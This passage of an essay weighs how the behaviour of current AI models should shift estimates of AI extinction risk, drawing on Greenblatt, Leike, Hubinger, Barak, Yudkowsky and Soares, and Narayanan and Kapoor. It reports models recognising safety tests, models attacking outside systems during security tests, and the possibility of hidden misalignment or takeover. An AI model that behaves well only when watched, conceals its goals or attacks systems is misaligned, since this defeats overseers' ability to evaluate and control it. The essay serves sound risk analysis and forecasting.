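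Patel asked Greenblatt how anyone could falsify a prediction of doom if better results mean things are getting worse. Greenblatt answered that rising scores do count as good news, since falling scores would be more worrying, but that models probably recognise most of these tests. Since early 2025 Greenblatt had expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme. That had roughly happened, except that OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Sol showed more of several kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.5. Models also attacked outside systems during security tests more often than Greenblatt had expected.

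Greenblatt's forecast could have failed, and in part it did. But he was recalling it in an interview, and people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

Developers can sometimes test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Anthropic found that one set of training data was making its model Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed the data. If awareness had been the main reason for the good behaviour, the model should then have behaved worse. Instead, it ended up less aware and less misaligned. Other changes in training may have helped, and the result covers only one model from 2025. Still, a listener who suspected that model of concealing misalignment should have become less suspicious of it.

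### Whether weak models are a guide to strong ones

In the example, stronger systems were twice as likely to have the trait if today's models had it. People disagree most about this step. If stronger systems had a 90% chance of having the trait either way, extinction by this path would be 13.5% likely, and testing today's models wouldn't change that estimate.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold something close to this view. In their 2025 book, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). A supplement to the book, which readers discuss under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, divides history into the time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, when people can study its failures, and the time after, when one failure is final.

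Testing an AI before it can take over is like testing a co-worker, Bob, before making him dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out. He wouldn't face the temptations of a real dictator, such as ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Likewise, an AI that can't take over has little reason to try, so its restraint is weak evidence about what it would do if it could. Researchers might simulate the opportunity, but they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the simulation was close enough, and nobody could fully test that theory in advance.

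They think slow progress doesn't solve this problem. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the book's website, says that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good outcome for humanity.

In his review, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, calls the division into Before and After ["anti empirical"](#) because it seems that no progress on today's models could change the authors' minds.

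Barak imagines many generations of Bobs working as interns, then as managers, and perhaps as mayors, before anyone puts one in charge of a country. To fool everyone, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak thinks it much more likely that people would see larger and larger failures along the way.

The replies to Barak accept that people would see failures but doubt that this would be enough, because developers fix the failures they can see and nobody can check their methods against an AI that could take over until one exists. Barak answers that if a tendency to act covertly grows, it should grow gradually from one generation to the next and become visible well before it is deadly. Another participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they differ in ways that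 affect the machine, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the new conditions for AI do.

Barak also asked what evidence from current models would change their view. One person who shares their concern named near-zero failure rates on safety tests within a model's abilities, and a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. Either would substantially change this person's expectations, though probably not their overall view. By the balance rule, the failures that models still show must then count slightly in favour of danger. Someone can consistently think that no behaviour by weak models is informative, but they then have to base their whole case on theory and can't cite the attack on Hugging Face as support.

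In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Barak thinks that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes.

### What Hubinger and Leike learned from current models

Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% made headlines in September 2026, had written ten months earlier that most current models were "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he explains why he was still very worried. At the beginning of 2024 he had given probabilities for three ways in which training might produce catastrophically misaligned systems:

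| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Rewards that bring out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Rewards for long tasks in the real world, such as running a company | 20–25% | no new figure |

Hubinger lowered the first figure because developers had trained much larger models on text without creating a system with its own goals. The midpoints of the ranges give a Bayes factor of about 0.4. Models had shown misaligned personas, but these were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions. Developers had hardly begun the kind of training that might cause the third danger, so its absence was to be expected whether or not the danger was real.

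One reply to Hubinger's essay argues that people have learned more about the hard part than he suggests. Many earlier arguments assumed that intelligence would look like ruthless optimisation, and the reply says the way developers build today's AI has shown that it needn't. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* goes further, arguing that getting AI to do what its users intend is "basically happening", since models have stayed nice while developers trained them harder and made them smarter.

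Leike falls between these positions. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved.

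Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He is hopeful because he thinks people only need to build a model about as good as they are at alignment research, which they can check and then trust to align a superintelligence. If he is right, lessons from today's models only have to hold for a model much closer to today's than a superintelligence would be. A reader commenting under his post objects that a field run by copies of one model would lack the independent mistakes that let human scientists correct each other. Adding more copies might therefore help little, just as adding more experts with the same training might.

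Leike wrote in January 2026, before the attacks of that summer. A reader who lowered their estimate because of his results should have raised it again, at least partly, when the attacks became known.

### How far good behaviour has moved people

Other researchers have also lowered their estimates after watching models behave better than they expected. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses DeepSeek r1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length. The model could have reasoned about deceiving its developers, but its reasoning in ordinary training showed no sign of this. In 2022 the author would have guessed that the first AI able to speed up alignment research tenfold had about a 25% chance of scheming. The author now says about 15%, a Bayes factor of roughly 0.5, but has hardly changed the estimate for vastly superhuman AI and supports a ban on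 developing superintelligence. The author also warns against learning only from bad surprises.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved much further. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Using the midpoint of each range, this multiplies the odds of extinction by about 0.085.

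Dalrymple's estimate of extinction fell more sharply than the other author's estimate of scheming. This is surprising, because evidence about today's models should affect an estimate of extinction less than an estimate of scheming. In the invented example, proof that today's models lacked the trait would lower the probability of extinction only from 5.4% to 4.5%. Dalrymple thinks current models are more aligned than he expected, but he is also optimistic about using AI to supervise stronger AI, which is relevant to the second step, whether safeguards fail. Anyone who wants to learn from his change of mind should ask how much of it came from each view.

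### Whether these probabilities have any basis

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to most of the numbers above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough has happened. A second is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts, using the frequency of small impacts and the physics of big ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. A third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

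Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of very rare events are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. They suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because of selection effects.

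Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments might restrict people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify. They don't object to giving probabilities to unique events in general, which Scott Alexander has defended. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which may be a good principle for governments but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

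Another reader argued that better data wouldn't give AI risk the kind of baseline that asteroid risk has. Astronomers can say how dangerous an asteroid is if nobody acts, because its path doesn't depend on what people do until they try to divert it. AI is different because companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. A probability of extinction therefore means little without an assumption about what people will do, such as the one that came with Christiano's coin flip.

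The objection is a strong one against treating 10% as a measurement. The balance rule doesn't resolve it, since a person can obey the rule from a starting point of 0.01% or 50%. But the rule does connect an uncheckable estimate to predictions that people can check. With the figures used earlier, a listener who puts extinction at 10% should give an incident in the coming year a 72% chance. Someone at 50% should give it 80%, and someone at 0.1% should give it 70%. These forecasts are so close that the outcome would hardly favour one estimate over another, which is also why the best question that Rosenberg and colleagues found was expected to narrow the gap between sceptics and the concerned so little.

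### Predictions written in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting things that people can check, such as AI's abilities and its effects on the economy. Forecasters can do the same for AI misbehaviour. A useful prediction includes the event, the date, who will judge it, and how probable the event is if AI is going to kill everyone and if it isn't.

For example, a listener who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might ask whether, by the end of 2027, METR or AISI will report that a newly released model attacked an outside system after its testers had plainly told it not to. If they think this is 50% likely in a world heading for extinction and 20% likely otherwise, they should write down that they will raise their estimate to 22% if it happens and lower it to 6.5% if it doesn't. They should also decide now what would convince them that a model had recognised the test, so that they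 can't use that explanation only when they dislike the result.

Several people have published predictions and then scored them. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described how AI might develop over the following years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable things had run at about 65% of the predicted pace:

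| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a test of fixing software by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion in June | reached by October |
| No more incidents in normal use as extreme as those of 2023–24 | unclear |

The last prediction is the only one in the table about misbehaviour, and the hardest to score. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters had excluded anything that users deliberately prompted, but users only partly prompted Grok's statement. A clearer rule for mixed cases would have settled how to score it.

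Forecasters outside the project also made errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey taken at the start of that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents overestimated the best score on the same software test by December, expecting 88% when it was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to explain away contrary evidence.

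These scores mostly measure how fast AI improves, so they bear on when strong systems will arrive more than on what those systems will do. The essay on reasoning models is more relevant to danger. It gives probabilities for six predictions, including a 70% chance that three older models will be able to follow the topics in at least 99% of the written reasoning of ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026. Since 2026 is almost over, researchers could soon check this. If the prediction is wrong, one of the essay's reasons for lowering its estimate of scheming from 25% to 15% will be weaker, and the estimate should rise part of the way back to 25%.
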